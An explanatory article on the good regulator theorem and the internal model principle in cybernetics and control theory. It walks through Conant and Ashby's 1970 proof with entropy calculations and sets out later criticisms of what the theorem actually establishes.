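# The Good Regulator Theorem and the Internal Model Principle: Does Control Require a Model?

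## What regulators and models are

The good regulator theorem and the internal model principle are mathematical results about whether something that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them. The good regulator theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it in 1970 in a paper whose title gives their answer, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham stated in 1976, belongs to control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and thermostats.

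Conant and Ashby wrote for designers of regulators and for students of the brain. Designers had treated model-building as one optional method among several. If a model were necessary, someone planning traffic control for an airport could start building one without fearing that the work would be wasted. Students of the brain had often suggested that it works by modelling its environment, and a proof would give them reason to look for the model. Yet researchers in artificial life, who build simulated and robotic creatures, have produced many agents that do their tasks without any apparent model, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the words "regulator" and "model".

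### The parts of a thermostat

A household thermostat has nearly all the parts that the theorems deal with. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of the engineering textbook *Feedback Control of Dynamic Systems*, describes one on a night when it is 50 °F (10 °C) outside and the thermostat is set to 55 °F. At six in the morning the setting goes up to 65 °F (about 18 °C). The thermostat opens the gas valve, the furnace delivers heat faster than the house loses it, and the room warms to slightly above the setting. The furnace then shuts off, and the room cools to slightly below the setting before the furnace lights again.

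The house is the *system*, the thing being regulated. Control engineers call it the *plant* and usually count the furnace as part of it. The thermostat is the *regulator* or *controller*, which acts on the system to keep outcomes steady or within a desired range. Heat leaking through the walls, wind and open doors are *disturbances*, outside influences that push the outcome away from what the householder wants. The *outcome* is the room temperature that results from the disturbances and the furnace together. Virgo and colleagues call the acceptable states the *good set*, and their example is every state of the environment with a temperature between 19 and 25 °C. On their account, a designer or an observer supplies the good set, and it is not a physical property of the thermostat.

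A regulator's *policy* is the rule that turns its inputs into actions. This thermostat's policy is to run the furnace below a lower threshold, shut it off above an upper one, and leave it as it is in between. Because of that middle band, the temperature alone does not determine the action. At 65 °F, the furnace is on while the room is warming and off while it is cooling, so the policy must also take the furnace's current state as an input. A policy may give a probability for each action instead of a single action, for instance "light the furnace with probability 0.7".

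A thermostat works by *feedback*. It measures the outcome, compares it with the setting and acts on the difference, or error. *Feedforward* means measuring the disturbance itself and acting before an error appears. A heating system with a thermometer on the outside wall could light the furnace when a cold front arrived, while the living room was still warm. Some engineers use "feedforward" more loosely, for any control that ignores the current state of the system. Conant and Ashby illustrate the difference with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat when the blood cools, which is feedback. Ordinarily, though, the skin senses the cold first, which allows feedforward. If an experimenter drives ice-cold air past the animal, a sensitive recorder in its brain shows the temperature rising without falling first.

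In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby argued that feedback is a poor method of regulation. He gave the example of a water bath controlled by a thermostat. When someone lowers a cold flask into the bath, the thermostat receives no information about the flask until the water begins to cool. A feedback regulator gets its information from the variable it is holding steady, so the steadier it holds that variable, the less information it receives, and it can never eliminate error entirely. A regulator that responds directly to the disturbance can in principle be perfect, and Conant and Ashby mainly had this kind in mind in 1970.

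Engineers still use feedback, partly because it makes control less dependent on an accurate model. The textbook chapter compares two cruise controls for a car that gains 10 mph for each extra degree of throttle and loses 5 mph for each 1% of uphill grade. The open-loop controller ignores the speedometer and sets the throttle, in degrees, to one tenth of the desired speed. With a desired speed of 65 mph, the car goes exactly 65 on a level road but slows to 60 on a 1% grade. The feedback controller sets the throttle to ten times the error, which is the desired speed minus the actual speed. The car then runs about 0.6 mph slow on a level road, but the 1% grade slows it by only about 0.05 mph more. If the engine weakens so that each degree of throttle yields 9 mph, then by the same equations the open-loop car drops to 58.5 mph on a level road, while the feedback car loses only another 0.07 mph.

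The open-loop controller's "one tenth" is the inverse of the car's response to the throttle, and the control is only as good as that number. The feedback controller has no such number in it, only a large gain of the right sign, so it seems to do without a model. *Historical Introduction*, the first chapter of the textbook *Control Theory for Physicists*, states that all controller design implies a model of the system, explicit or not, and that the quality of the control depends on the quality of the model. That may well be true of designers, who have to know at least whether opening the throttle raises or lowers the speed. But it does not follow that the device they build contains a model, and the theorems are about the device.

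### Entropy and requisite variety

A theorem about good regulators needs a measure of "good". Conant and Ashby mention three. One can ask that every outcome fall in the good set. Where outcomes are numbers, one can ask that their root-mean-square deviation be small. Or one can ask that their *entropy* be small, entropy being Claude Shannon's measure, in bits, of how spread out a probability distribution is. They chose entropy, since it also works when outcomes have names and no numerical scale, such as the species of fish that a trawler catches. For outcomes *z* with probabilities p(z), the entropy is

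H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

Suppose a householder records only whether the room is comfortable or cold. If a poor thermostat gives each result half the time, the entropy is −0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. If a better one keeps the room comfortable 90% of the time, the entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits. A thermostat that never fails has an entropy of 0, but so does one that leaves the room permanently cold, because entropy measures only how constant the outcome is. Ashby had written in 1956 that a good thermostat must keep the temperature within close limits and that these must also be the desired limits. Low entropy guarantees only the first condition.

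The 1970 theorem grew out of an earlier result in the same book, the law of requisite variety. Ashby defined *variety* as the number of distinct possibilities, or its logarithm. He imagined a game in which a player D (for disturbance) picks a row of a table, and a player R (for regulator) sees the row and picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome. If no column contains the same outcome twice, R must answer different rows with different columns to get the same outcome. With nine rows and three columns, at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes must occur over all of D's moves, however well R plays. In logarithms, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of D minus the variety of R. To hold the outcome constant in such a game, a regulator therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

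This is a statement about how many responses a regulator has. It leads to a further question of how those responses correspond to the states of the system, and the word "model" refers to that correspondence.

### Five meanings of "model"

Conant and Ashby found regulation easy to define and models very hard. They started with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, with every length shrunk by the same factor. They then listed a relief model of Switzerland, which may exaggerate the heights; a subway map, which keeps only the connections; and a flow of electrons through conducting sheets, which can model the groundwater of Arizona. They wrote that the examples could go on varying "without the appearance of any natural boundary dividing model from non-model", and conceded that one might make almost any claim true, including their own title, by adjusting the definitions. *When Do Neural Networks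 Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term "world model", now common in machine learning, still lacks a precise definition, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds it used for video generators, learned simulators and several other things.

In the debate over regulators the word has five main meanings.

1. The regulator's output is a function of the system's state. This is Conant and Ashby's sense: to each state of the system there corresponds exactly one response, though several states may share a response.
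2. The controller contains a copy of the disturbance's dynamics. This is the sense in the internal model principle: if the disturbance is a wave with a certain period, some part of the controller can generate a wave with that period on its own.
3. An observer can consistently attribute beliefs to the regulator. Virgo and colleagues assign to each internal state of the regulator a set of environment states, those it supposedly considers possible, and require that the assignments stay coherent as sensor readings change the internal state.
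4. An outsider can compute the environment's laws from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from an agent's policy and its goals and recover a model that predicts what the environment will do.
5. The agent holds an internal representation that it uses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands by way of the robot's position on a simplified floor plan.

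The claim that control requires a model can thus be true of a device in one sense and false in another. The thermostat's action is a function of the system's state, provided that the state includes whether the furnace is burning, so by Conant and Ashby's definition the thermostat is a model of the house. (A thermostat wired backwards, so that the furnace burns when the room is hot, would also satisfy the definition.) But a simple thermostat contains no copy of the disturbance's dynamics, since nothing in it reproduces the daily cycle of outdoor temperature. An observer could also interpret "furnace off" as the belief that the room is no colder than the lower threshold, and this interpretation would hold from one reading to the next.

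An outsider who watched the thermostat's choices would learn its thresholds but very little about how fast the house cools. It is harder to say whether the thermostat has an internal representation that it uses. Its sensor carries information about the temperature, and its switch depends on the sensor. But Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude "world models" that follow trivially from a network's data or task, and a bare sensor reading would probably not meet them.

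The meanings also differ in where they place the model. A copy of the disturbance's dynamics is a part of the controller that an engineer could point to on a diagram. Beliefs in the sense of Virgo and colleagues depend partly on the observer. Different observers might attribute different beliefs to the same machine, though its behaviour limits what any observer can consistently attribute. The meanings are still linked. For example, Baltieri and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, proved that whenever an autonomous system, which runs without outside input, has an internal model in the control engineer's sense, an observer can also interpret it as reasoning about its environment by Bayes' rule.

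Each theorem proves that success under certain conditions implies a model in one of the five senses, so none proves that control as such requires a model in all five. The theorems define success differently and assume different conditions. Conant and Ashby define success as the lowest achievable entropy of outcomes and assume that the regulator is no more complex than necessary. The internal model principle covers certain classes of regulation problem, and its conclusion depends on the assumptions that define them. Richens and colleagues define success as keeping *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable performance, below a bound across a large and varied set of goals, and they assume that the agent can fully observe its environment.

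Virgo and colleagues set the weakest requirement, which is that the regulator keep itself and its environment inside the good set from some suitable starting point. An observer can then attribute beliefs to the regulator, but they accept that the resulting model may be trivial. A regulator with a single internal state, to which the observer assigns the same set of possibilities at every moment, would still count as having a model. Li and colleagues offer experimental criteria rather than a theorem of this form. An experimenter can use them to check whether a given network has learned a representation of the world and computes its output from it.

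## Conant and Ashby's theorem of 1970 and its proof

By 1970 researchers were modelling the air traffic around New York, the hormone balance of pregnant sheep and the movement of money among banking centres. Conant and Ashby meant their theorem to turn such modelling "from optional to compulsory". They also meant it to found a "theoretical neurology" by proving what any brain must do to keep an organism alive.

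Conant and Ashby's paper is nine pages long. Most of it defines "regulation" and "model", and the proof relies on only one fact about entropy.

### A hunter and a pheasant

Conant and Ashby took their account of regulation from Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), which distinguishes five sets of events. They illustrated it with a hunter who fires at a passing pheasant.

- D holds the disturbances: the angle at which the bird comes, the hunter's posture at that moment, the wind and the light.
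- S holds the events in the system, here everything in the motion of bird and gun outside the hunter's brain.
- R holds the events in the regulator, the hunter's brain.
- Z holds all the possible outcomes.
- G is the part of Z that counts as good, the outcomes in which the shot hits the bird.

Three mappings connect the sets. The disturbance produces an event in the system (φ: D → S) and an event in the regulator (ρ: D → R), and these two events together produce the outcome (ψ: S × R → Z). The hunter is a good regulator if

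ψ(φ(d), ρ(d)) lies in G for every d in D.

In words, whatever the bird and the wind do, his response combines with them to give a hit. The definition doesn't require events to have a numerical scale, or anything to be linear or continuous. An event may also include what happened earlier, so the definition covers regulators with a memory.

For the theorem, though, Conant and Ashby dropped G and measured success by the outcome entropy, H(Z). They called a regulator *optimal* if it makes H(Z) as small as possible, so a hunter who misses every bird is optimal too, because the outcome never varies. Where outcomes are numbers, they expected entropy and root-mean-square deviation to tend to agree, since a constant outcome makes both zero. They admitted that a mathematician could devise exceptions, which is not hard. A bath that spends equal time at each of eight readings within a tenth of a degree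 has an entropy of 3 bits and almost no deviation, while one that is scalding half the time and freezing the other half has an entropy of only 1 bit but a large deviation.

### Error control and cause control

The hunter's brain gets its information about the disturbance directly, by watching the bird and feeling the wind. Conant and Ashby called this *cause-controlled* regulation, their name for feedforward. They called feedback *error-controlled* regulation, because the regulator learns of the disturbance only through its effect on the system.

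The distinction came from Conant's earlier paper, *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (1969), which tied regulation to transinformation, the number of bits that the regulator's behaviour carries about the system's. Conant showed that an error-controlled regulator is essentially a coding device that exploits constraints in the sequence of its inputs. A feedback heater, for instance, can compensate for the weather partly because one cold hour tends to follow another. If each hour's temperature were independent of the others, the last error would not help predict the next disturbance.

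In the 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby restated Ashby's earlier criticism of feedback in terms of information. Under error control, information about the disturbance reaches the outcome, so H(Z) cannot fall to zero, whereas under cause control it can in principle. They therefore called error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior", to be kept in reserve for when cause control fails, and wrote that higher organisms evolve away from it. Their only evidence for the evolutionary claim was the cow, whose skin senses the cold before its blood cools.

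### The kind of model in the theorem

Conant and Ashby hoped to replace the loose word "model" with a mathematical one, and the obvious candidate was *isomorphism*, or sameness of structure. Clocks illustrate a related idea. When a 24-hour clock reads 20:00, a 12-hour clock reads 8. Ten hours later, the first reads 06:00 and the second reads 6, which is what 06:00 converts to. Converting the time before the wait gives the same result as converting it afterward, and a mapping with this property is a *homomorphism*. The 12-hour clock is a coarser copy because 8:00 and 20:00 share a position on it. If the mapping never merged two states, it would be an isomorphism.

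For machines with inputs, internal states and outputs, Conant and Ashby cited a definition by Hartmanis and Stearns (1966) that requires three such mappings, one for each. But they found many looser variants. One ignores the works inside both machines and compares only what goes in with what comes out. There seemed to be as many definitions of isomorphism as of model, so they picked out a single case that they thought worth stating. Let the system turn an input i into the event σ(i), and let the regulator turn the same input into ρ(i). The regulator is a model of the system if there is a mapping h such that

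ρ(i) = h(σ(i)) for every input i.

Anyone who knows h and what the system did can then work out what the regulator did. This condition is weaker than the one the two clocks meet, because it leaves out how one event leads to the next. Virgo and colleagues describe the intuition behind Conant and Ashby's idea as a controller that has to behave like the system in order to predict it, but the theorem's condition does not include prediction.

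### The theorem, step by step

By the theorem, the "simplest optimal regulator" of a system produces events that a mapping h: S → R connects to the system's events. The proof starts from S, R, Z and ψ, and from a fixed probability p(s) for each state of the system. The regulator's policy is a set of conditional probabilities p(r|s), one for each action in each state. Together these fix how often each outcome occurs:

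p(z) = Σ p(s) p(r|s), summed over all pairs (s, r) with ψ(s, r) = z.

They therefore fix H(Z), and finding an optimal regulator means finding the policy that makes H(Z) smallest.

In a small example, a system has three equally likely states and the regulator has three actions. The cells give the outcomes.

| | r1 | r2 | r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | z1 | z3 | z2 |
| s2 | z2 | z1 | z1 |
| s3 | z3 | z2 | z1 |

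The outcome depends only on the state and the action, which is an assumption built into ψ. In state s1, action r2 gives z3 every time. The outcome can therefore vary only because the system's state varies or because the regulator behaves randomly within a state.

**An optimal regulator never lets one state lead to two outcomes.** This is the lemma, and Conant and Ashby proved it by contradiction. Suppose that an optimal policy sometimes uses r and sometimes r′ in a certain state, and that these give different outcomes, z and z′. Write a for the overall probability of z, counting every state in which it occurs, and b for that of z′. Suppose that a is at least as large as b. Now let the regulator use r slightly more often in that state and r′ slightly less, so that a small probability Δ moves from z′ to z. The state itself occurs as often as before, and no other outcome changes. The two outcomes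 now contribute

−(a + Δ) log₂(a + Δ) − (b − Δ) log₂(b − Δ)

to the entropy. The slope of this expression as Δ grows is log₂[(b − Δ)/(a + Δ)], which is negative because b − Δ is smaller than a + Δ. So the entropy falls. But the policy was supposed to have the lowest entropy possible, which is a contradiction. If z′ is the commoner outcome, the same argument works with the shift reversed. Conant and Ashby took the underlying fact as known: making two unequal probabilities more unequal always lowers entropy.

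In the example, let the regulator toss a fair coin between r1 and r2 in s1, and use r2 in s2 and r3 in s3. The coin sends s1 to z1 half the time and to z3 the other half. Overall, z1 has probability 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 and z3 has 1/6. The entropy is

(5/6) log₂(6/5) + (1/6) log₂ 6 ≈ 0.22 + 0.43 = 0.65 bits.

Since z1 is already the more common outcome, the regulator should favour r1. If it chooses r1 three times in four, the entropy drops to 0.41 bits, and if it always chooses r1, the entropy is 0.

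The lemma still allows an optimal regulator to vary its action within a state, provided that all the actions it uses there have the same result. In s2, for example, it could toss a coin between r2 and r3, since both give z1. Conant and Ashby's last step is to pick one of those actions for each state and use it every time. The outcomes stay the same, so the new policy is still optimal. Each state now has exactly one action, so the policy is a mapping from S to R, which completes the proof. They called such a policy the simplest "in an obvious sense", because all its probabilities are ones and zeros.

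Here are some policies for the example, with the action or actions used in each state.

| In s1 | In s2 | In s3 | Outcomes | H(Z) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 or r2, fair coin | r2 | r3 | z1 5/6, z3 1/6 | 0.65 |
| r2 | r2 | r3 | z1 2/3, z3 1/3 | 0.92 |
| r1 | r2 or r3, fair coin | r3 | always z1 | 0 |
| r1 | r2 | r3 | always z1 | 0 |
| r1 | r3 | r3 | always z1 | 0 |
| r3 | r1 | r2 | always z2 | 0 |

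The regulator in the second row is a mapping, but it performs worse than the coin-tosser above it. By the theorem, a regulator that is both optimal and simple must be a mapping, but the converse does not hold.

Conant and Ashby assumed for convenience that all optimal policies produce the same outcome probabilities, and said that the general case would complicate the proof without affecting it in any essential way. The last row shows that the example breaks this assumption, since one optimal policy always gives z1 and another always gives z2. They were right that the proof still works, because the lemma applies to any policy with minimal entropy and the last step does not change that policy's outcomes.

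The policies in the fourth and fifth rows are both optimal, but their actions reveal different amounts about the system. The policy that uses r1, r2 and r3 for the three states has a different action for each state, so the action carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits about the state. The policy that uses r1, r3 and r3 has the same action for s2 and s3, so the action carries only 0.92 bits. Conant and Ashby's notion of simplicity does not favour either policy. In the abstract they wrote that the regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system, which fits only the one-to-one policy, but their proof yields a mapping that may merge states.

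### What Conant and Ashby added after the proof

In a comment after the proof, Conant and Ashby conceded that some regulators, such as the one in the third row, are not mappings but are just as successful as the simplest ones. They called these regulators "unnecessarily complex". As Virgo and colleagues point out, the "every" in Conant and Ashby's title therefore covers only optimal regulators without unnecessary randomness.

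They also drew a practical lesson: a designer looking for the best regulator need only search among mappings. In the example, this reduces an infinite number of policies to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, but does not identify the three that have zero entropy. Suppose that the regulator tosses a coin between r1 and r2 in s1, uses r2 in s2 and uses r1 in s3. Then z1 and z3 each occur half the time, and the entropy is 1 bit. Replacing the coin toss with either action lowers the entropy to 0.92 bits. The regulator is then a mapping, but it is still far from the best. With ten actions and twenty states, there are 10²⁰ mappings to search.

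Conant and Ashby held that the proof applies to both error control and cause control, because the regulator's inputs do not appear in it. Under error control, the regulator's events are a mapping of the system's events. Conant and Ashby thought the modelling was stronger under cause control, where the regulator and the system receive the same input and a mapping connects their outputs. This is the condition ρ(i) = h(σ(i)) from their discussion of models. In both cases, the regulator in the proof can choose a separate action for each state, as if it could always tell the states apart. A thermostat that detects a cold front only when the room cools has fewer policies available. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), objects that the proof therefore solves a different problem from the one Conant and Ashby had set out.

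The proof requires the probabilities p(s) to stay fixed, but Conant and Ashby argued in their last comment that the theorem still holds over any period in which the probabilities hardly change. As they drift, the best mapping drifts too, so a time-varying system needs a time-varying model. For example, suppose that a system always ends in z1 from state s2 and in z2 from s3, whatever the regulator does, and that the regulator can choose between z1 and z2 only in s1. If s1, s2 and s3 have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, it should choose z1 in s1, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit for z2. If s2 and s3 swap probabilities, it should choose z2, even though the probability of s1 and the effects of the actions in it are the same. In the mapping that Conant and Ashby called a model, the action for one state thus depends on how often the other states occur, as well as on how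 the system responds.

### Brains and designers

Conant and Ashby concluded that success in regulation implies a sufficiently similar model of the system, whether someone built the model deliberately or it developed as the regulator improved. On this view, an airport control tower that reached the best possible performance by trial and error would model the traffic, just as one that began with a simulation would.

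Conant and Ashby compared the study of the brain with the study of the heart. Two centuries earlier, they wrote, people assumed that whatever the heart did as a pump was right. Hydraulic engineers have since learned enough about pumps to know what a heart should do and to measure how efficiently it does it. Conant and Ashby expected the theory of regulation to supply a similar standard for the brain. They argued that the brain must model its environment, so researchers could measure how well it does so instead of asking whether it does.

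Virgo and colleagues say Conant and Ashby's paper influenced some work on the free energy principle, a theory of brains and living things associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The Santa Fe Institute's press included the paper in *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*. Crutchfield's commentary for that volume, *Requisite Complexity*, presents today's research on complex systems as a revival and extension of cybernetics.

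The claim about the brain goes further than the proof. In the abstract, Conant and Ashby wrote that a brain, so far as it is to be successful and efficient, must proceed "in learning" by forming models. But the proof compares finished policies and does not describe how a regulator gets from a poor policy to a good one. It also applies only to regulators that reach the exact minimum of entropy, and presumably no brain does.

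## What the 1970 theorem leaves unproved

Conant and Ashby's proof holds for the situation they set up, but critics object that this situation is far from what the title claims. Readers were slow to see how far, partly because the paper is hard to follow. Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes a 2016 blog post by the mathematician John Baez as an attempt to work out what Conant and Ashby were saying. Harwood looked for an explanation in control theory textbooks and found none, though he admits that his search was not exhaustive. A request for a rigorous proof on Stack Exchange had gone unanswered for five years, while the paper had more than 1,700 citations.

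### Regulators that ignore the system

By Conant and Ashby's definition, a regulator is a model of a system if its action is a function of the system's state. But a constant is a function too. In the three-by-three example, suppose that r3 gives z1 in state s1, where it used to give z2:

| | r1 | r2 | r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | z1 | z3 | z1 |
| s2 | z2 | z1 | z1 |
| s3 | z3 | z2 | z1 |

The regulator can now use r3 in every state and always get z1. This policy is deterministic and gives an entropy of 0, so it is one of the simplest optimal regulators and, by definition, a model of the system. But its action carries no information about the state. The theorem does not distinguish it from the policy that uses r1, r2 and r3, which is also optimal here.

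Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, makes the same point with a golfer. The system's state is the location of the hole, and the regulator's action is the angle of the putter, anywhere from 60 to 120 degrees. The ground slopes so that the ball drops in at any of these angles. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a good regulator and a function of the hole's location, but Thobani sees no interesting sense in which it models where the hole is. Harwood agrees about constant regulators and writes that the theorem gives at most a necessary condition for modelling the environment in the ordinary sense.

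Ashby's law of requisite variety is a partial reply. Suppose that r3 again gives z2 in s1, but now gives z3 in s2. Then no column contains the same outcome twice, so a regulator that holds the outcome constant must use a different action in each state. Anyone who knows its policy can work out the state from the action. Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem, titled another essay *Every Good Key Must Be a Model of the Lock It Opens*. The comparison suits this system, since a locksmith can learn a good deal about a lock from the key that fits it. It doesn't suit the system in which r3 always works, because a regulator there can use r3 in every state, and its action then doesn't reveal the state.

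The reply shows that in some systems a regulator's actions must carry information about the state, but this follows from the table of outcomes. The proof works for every table, including the one in which r3 always succeeds, so it can't establish that a good regulator's actions carry any information about the state.

### Regulators that see everything

The regulator in the proof can always distinguish the system's states. Wentworth's example is a regulator that outputs the state it receives unchanged. Its output is a function of the state, but producing it requires no inference.

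Wentworth thinks Conant and Ashby probably intended a better version of the theorem, in which the regulator receives an input that contains enough information to calculate the state. The proof still works, and the result is less empty. Suppose a heating regulator reads a weather forecast, sometimes in English and sometimes in French. The simplest optimal regulator responds to "frost" and "gel" in the same way because they describe the same weather, so it behaves as if it first worked out the weather and then chose an action. But a list that pairs each word with an action would produce the same behaviour without working out the weather, and the theorem doesn't establish which design a regulator uses.

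The theorem's conclusion can be false if the regulator has imperfect information about the system's state. Suppose a system has two equally likely states, s1 and s2. Using r1 in s1 or r2 in s2 gives z1, and any other combination gives z2. The regulator has a sensor that reports the right state 90% of the time. The best policy is to follow the sensor (or always to do the opposite), which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for a regulator that ignores the sensor. A regulator that follows the sensor uses r1 in s1 only 90% of the time, and r2 the other 10%. Under either policy, the action is a function of the sensor reading and not of the state, so no optimal regulator for this system is a model in the 1970 sense.

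Most real regulators lack perfect knowledge of the system they regulate. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that agents with bodies violate the assumption of perfect knowledge because they observe only part of their surroundings. One of Harwood's readers tried applying the theorem to the European Union's AI regulators, with the world's AI development as the system, and found that the assumption failed immediately. Wentworth's repaired theorem replaces the state with the posterior, the probabilities of the possible states given the regulator's evidence.

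Other readers of Harwood's post argue that the theorem excludes even an ordinary thermostat, which measures the outcome (the room temperature) and not the weather. In the proof, the action helps produce the outcome, so the outcome cannot also produce the action. Defenders reply that one can divide time into short steps, so that the temperature at one step affects the furnace at the next. The objectors answer that a thermostat works continuously and has no natural step.

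The defenders are probably right that short steps describe a thermostat well enough. But in their version, the thermostat must act at each step before it learns that step's weather, so it again chooses without seeing the state. Conant and Ashby's comment that the theorem applies to feedback therefore needs the extra assumption that earlier temperatures reveal the present state.

### Regulators that are merely good

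The theorem does not cover optimal regulators with unnecessary randomness, so Virgo and colleagues conclude that the 1970 paper does not strictly prove its title "even in its own terms". They credit Baez and Wentworth with noticing this in blog posts. Thobani summarizes the proof as showing only that if a good regulator exists, then some good regulator is a function of the system's state.

One can reply that a designer loses nothing by leaving out the randomness. Thobani doubts that this always makes the regulator simpler, since a device without noise may take more work to design than one with some. For example, if a valve sometimes sticks without ever affecting the outcome, an engineer would hardly call a replacement that never sticks a simpler design.

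The proof also doesn't cover regulators that fall slightly short of the optimum. In the original example, suppose the regulator uses r1 in s1 99% of the time and r2 the other 1%, and always uses r2 in s2 and r3 in s3. It gets z3 once in 300 times, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.03 bits. Most people would call it a good regulator, but it isn't a mapping.

A defender can reasonably answer that entropy varies continuously with the policy, so any regulator whose entropy is close enough to the minimum must have a policy close to an optimal one. It will therefore nearly always produce the same outcome in the same state. This answer gets weaker as performance drops, and it does not apply to a regulator that is far from optimal but good enough to keep a house warm or an animal alive.

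The lemma fails under the definition of good regulation that Conant and Ashby began with, which requires only that every outcome fall in the good set. Under identical conditions, a hunter may hit a bird in the wing on one occasion and in the body on another, and still be a good regulator. One can still construct a successful mapping by picking, for each state, one of the actions that lead to a hit. The proof takes one sentence and does not use entropy, but it does not show that the hunter himself follows a mapping.

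### Constant outcomes and good outcomes

A regulator can minimize the entropy of outcomes and still be useless, like the hunter who never hits a bird. Harwood reports Scholten's example of a thermostat that almost always brings a room to 350 °F (about 177 °C).

The entropy criterion sometimes favours failure. Suppose a city has dry weather on 70% of days and storms on 30%. Sweeping the streets leaves them clean on a dry day, but in a storm litter covers them whatever the sweepers do. If the city sweeps every day, the streets are clean 70% of the time and the entropy is 0.88 bits. If it never sweeps, the streets are always covered in litter and the entropy is 0. Never sweeping is therefore optimal by this measure. So is sweeping only during storms, which makes the city's action a function of the weather.

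One defence is that Conant and Ashby were open about their choice and used "good" to mean good at keeping outcomes regular. A reviewer of Thobani's paper suggested another, that they may have seen keeping the outcome within a narrow range as the hard part, and where the range lies as more a matter of choice. That is often true of a thermostat, which can hold a room at 19 °C or 25 °C if someone turns the dial, but it isn't true of the streets, because no policy keeps them clean in a storm.

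Wentworth offers a more general defence, which is to convert goodness into entropy. Attach a number of fair coin tosses to each outcome, with more tosses for worse outcomes, and count the results of the tosses as part of the outcome. Each toss adds one bit. If c(z) is the number of tosses attached to outcome z, the new entropy is

H(Z) + Σ p(z) c(z),

so bad outcomes now raise it. Suppose that dirty streets come with ten tosses and clean ones with none. Sweeping every day then gives 0.88 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.88 bits, and never sweeping gives 10 bits, so the better policy wins.

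The conversion can fail when the penalties are small, because the original entropy H(Z) is still in the sum. With only one toss for dirty streets, sweeping gives 0.88 + 0.3 = 1.18 bits and neglect gives 1 bit, so neglect again ranks above sweeping. Large enough penalties bring the ranking of policies as close as one likes to a ranking by average utility. For an exact match, the number of tosses for each outcome would have to depend on that outcome's probability, which the regulator controls.

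The tosses also break a premise of the 1970 proof, since the state and the action no longer fix the outcome. Wentworth conceded that the original proof does not cover this case. The proof is easy to extend, however, as long as the regulator sees the state. Entropy is a strictly concave function of the outcome probabilities, so if a regulator mixes two actions with different outcome distributions, shifting the mix toward one of them must lower the entropy. An optimal regulator can therefore still use a single action for each state.

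Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, replaces probabilities with algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given record. He calls a regulator good if the record of outcomes is simpler with it than without it. He proves that the greater the simplification, the more it favours pairs of world and regulator that have a lot of algorithmic information in common. The city that never sweeps would not count as a good regulator on this definition, because the record would be the same without a regulator. Scholten's thermostat still would, because "350 every hour" is a much shorter description than a list of temperatures that follow the weather.

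### What the mapping leaves out

The proof does not support the word "isomorphic" in Conant and Ashby's abstract, since its mapping may send several system states to the same regulator state. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* uses a weaker term, calling the regulator a homomorphic image of the system, but this also suggests too much. A homomorphism normally preserves some structure, as a 12-hour clock preserves the order in which hours follow one another, but the proof includes no rule for how one state of the system leads to another.

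A model may be better for leaving things out. A subway map omits distances but keeps the order of the stations, and a regulator that ignored irrelevant differences between states would be using its resources well. But in the original example, the policy that uses r1, r3 and r3 treats s2 and s3 alike only because the same action works in both. The two states could be as different as a cold front and a broken window, and could lead to entirely different conditions an hour later.

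The theorem's mapping also differs from what most engineers would call a model. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, a model takes a state and an action and gives the probabilities of the next state. It can therefore be used to predict the result of an untried action. Conant and Ashby's mapping is only a policy, which gives an action for each state. Some reinforcement learning methods are called "model-free" because they learn a policy without learning to predict the next state. A model-free method that finds a deterministic policy has still produced a model in the 1970 sense. The theorem therefore has no bearing on the choice between model-based and model-free methods, although people sometimes cite it in favour of model-based ones.

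The theorem is also set up as a single decision, in which the system is in some state, the regulator acts once, and an outcome follows. Conant and Ashby allowed events to depend on what happened earlier, so one could let S stand for the system's whole history and R for the whole sequence of responses. But then the conclusion holds for nearly any device, whether it regulates well or badly, because the responses of a deterministic device that always starts from the same internal state and receives all its input from the system are a function of the system's history.

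### How later authors cite the theorem

Thobani collects examples of researchers citing the theorem as proof that good control requires an internal model. Seligman, Railton, Baumeister and Sripada wrote in 2013 that the brain must "build and use" a model of its environment to regulate its interactions with that environment well. By a model they meant a representation that lets someone form expectations and simulate possible futures. Atkeson's 2020 advice to new robotics graduate students cites the theorem and the internal model principle as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

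Recent papers on world models continue the habit. *Business World Model* (2026) says the 1970 title implies that optimal regulation requires a model of the system's dynamics, if not an exact copy of the system, but the proof contains no dynamics. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites the theorem to claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of the environment. It adds that the model must capture every feature necessary for control, which may include temporal and social structures. That may be sensible advice, but it does not follow from the theorem.

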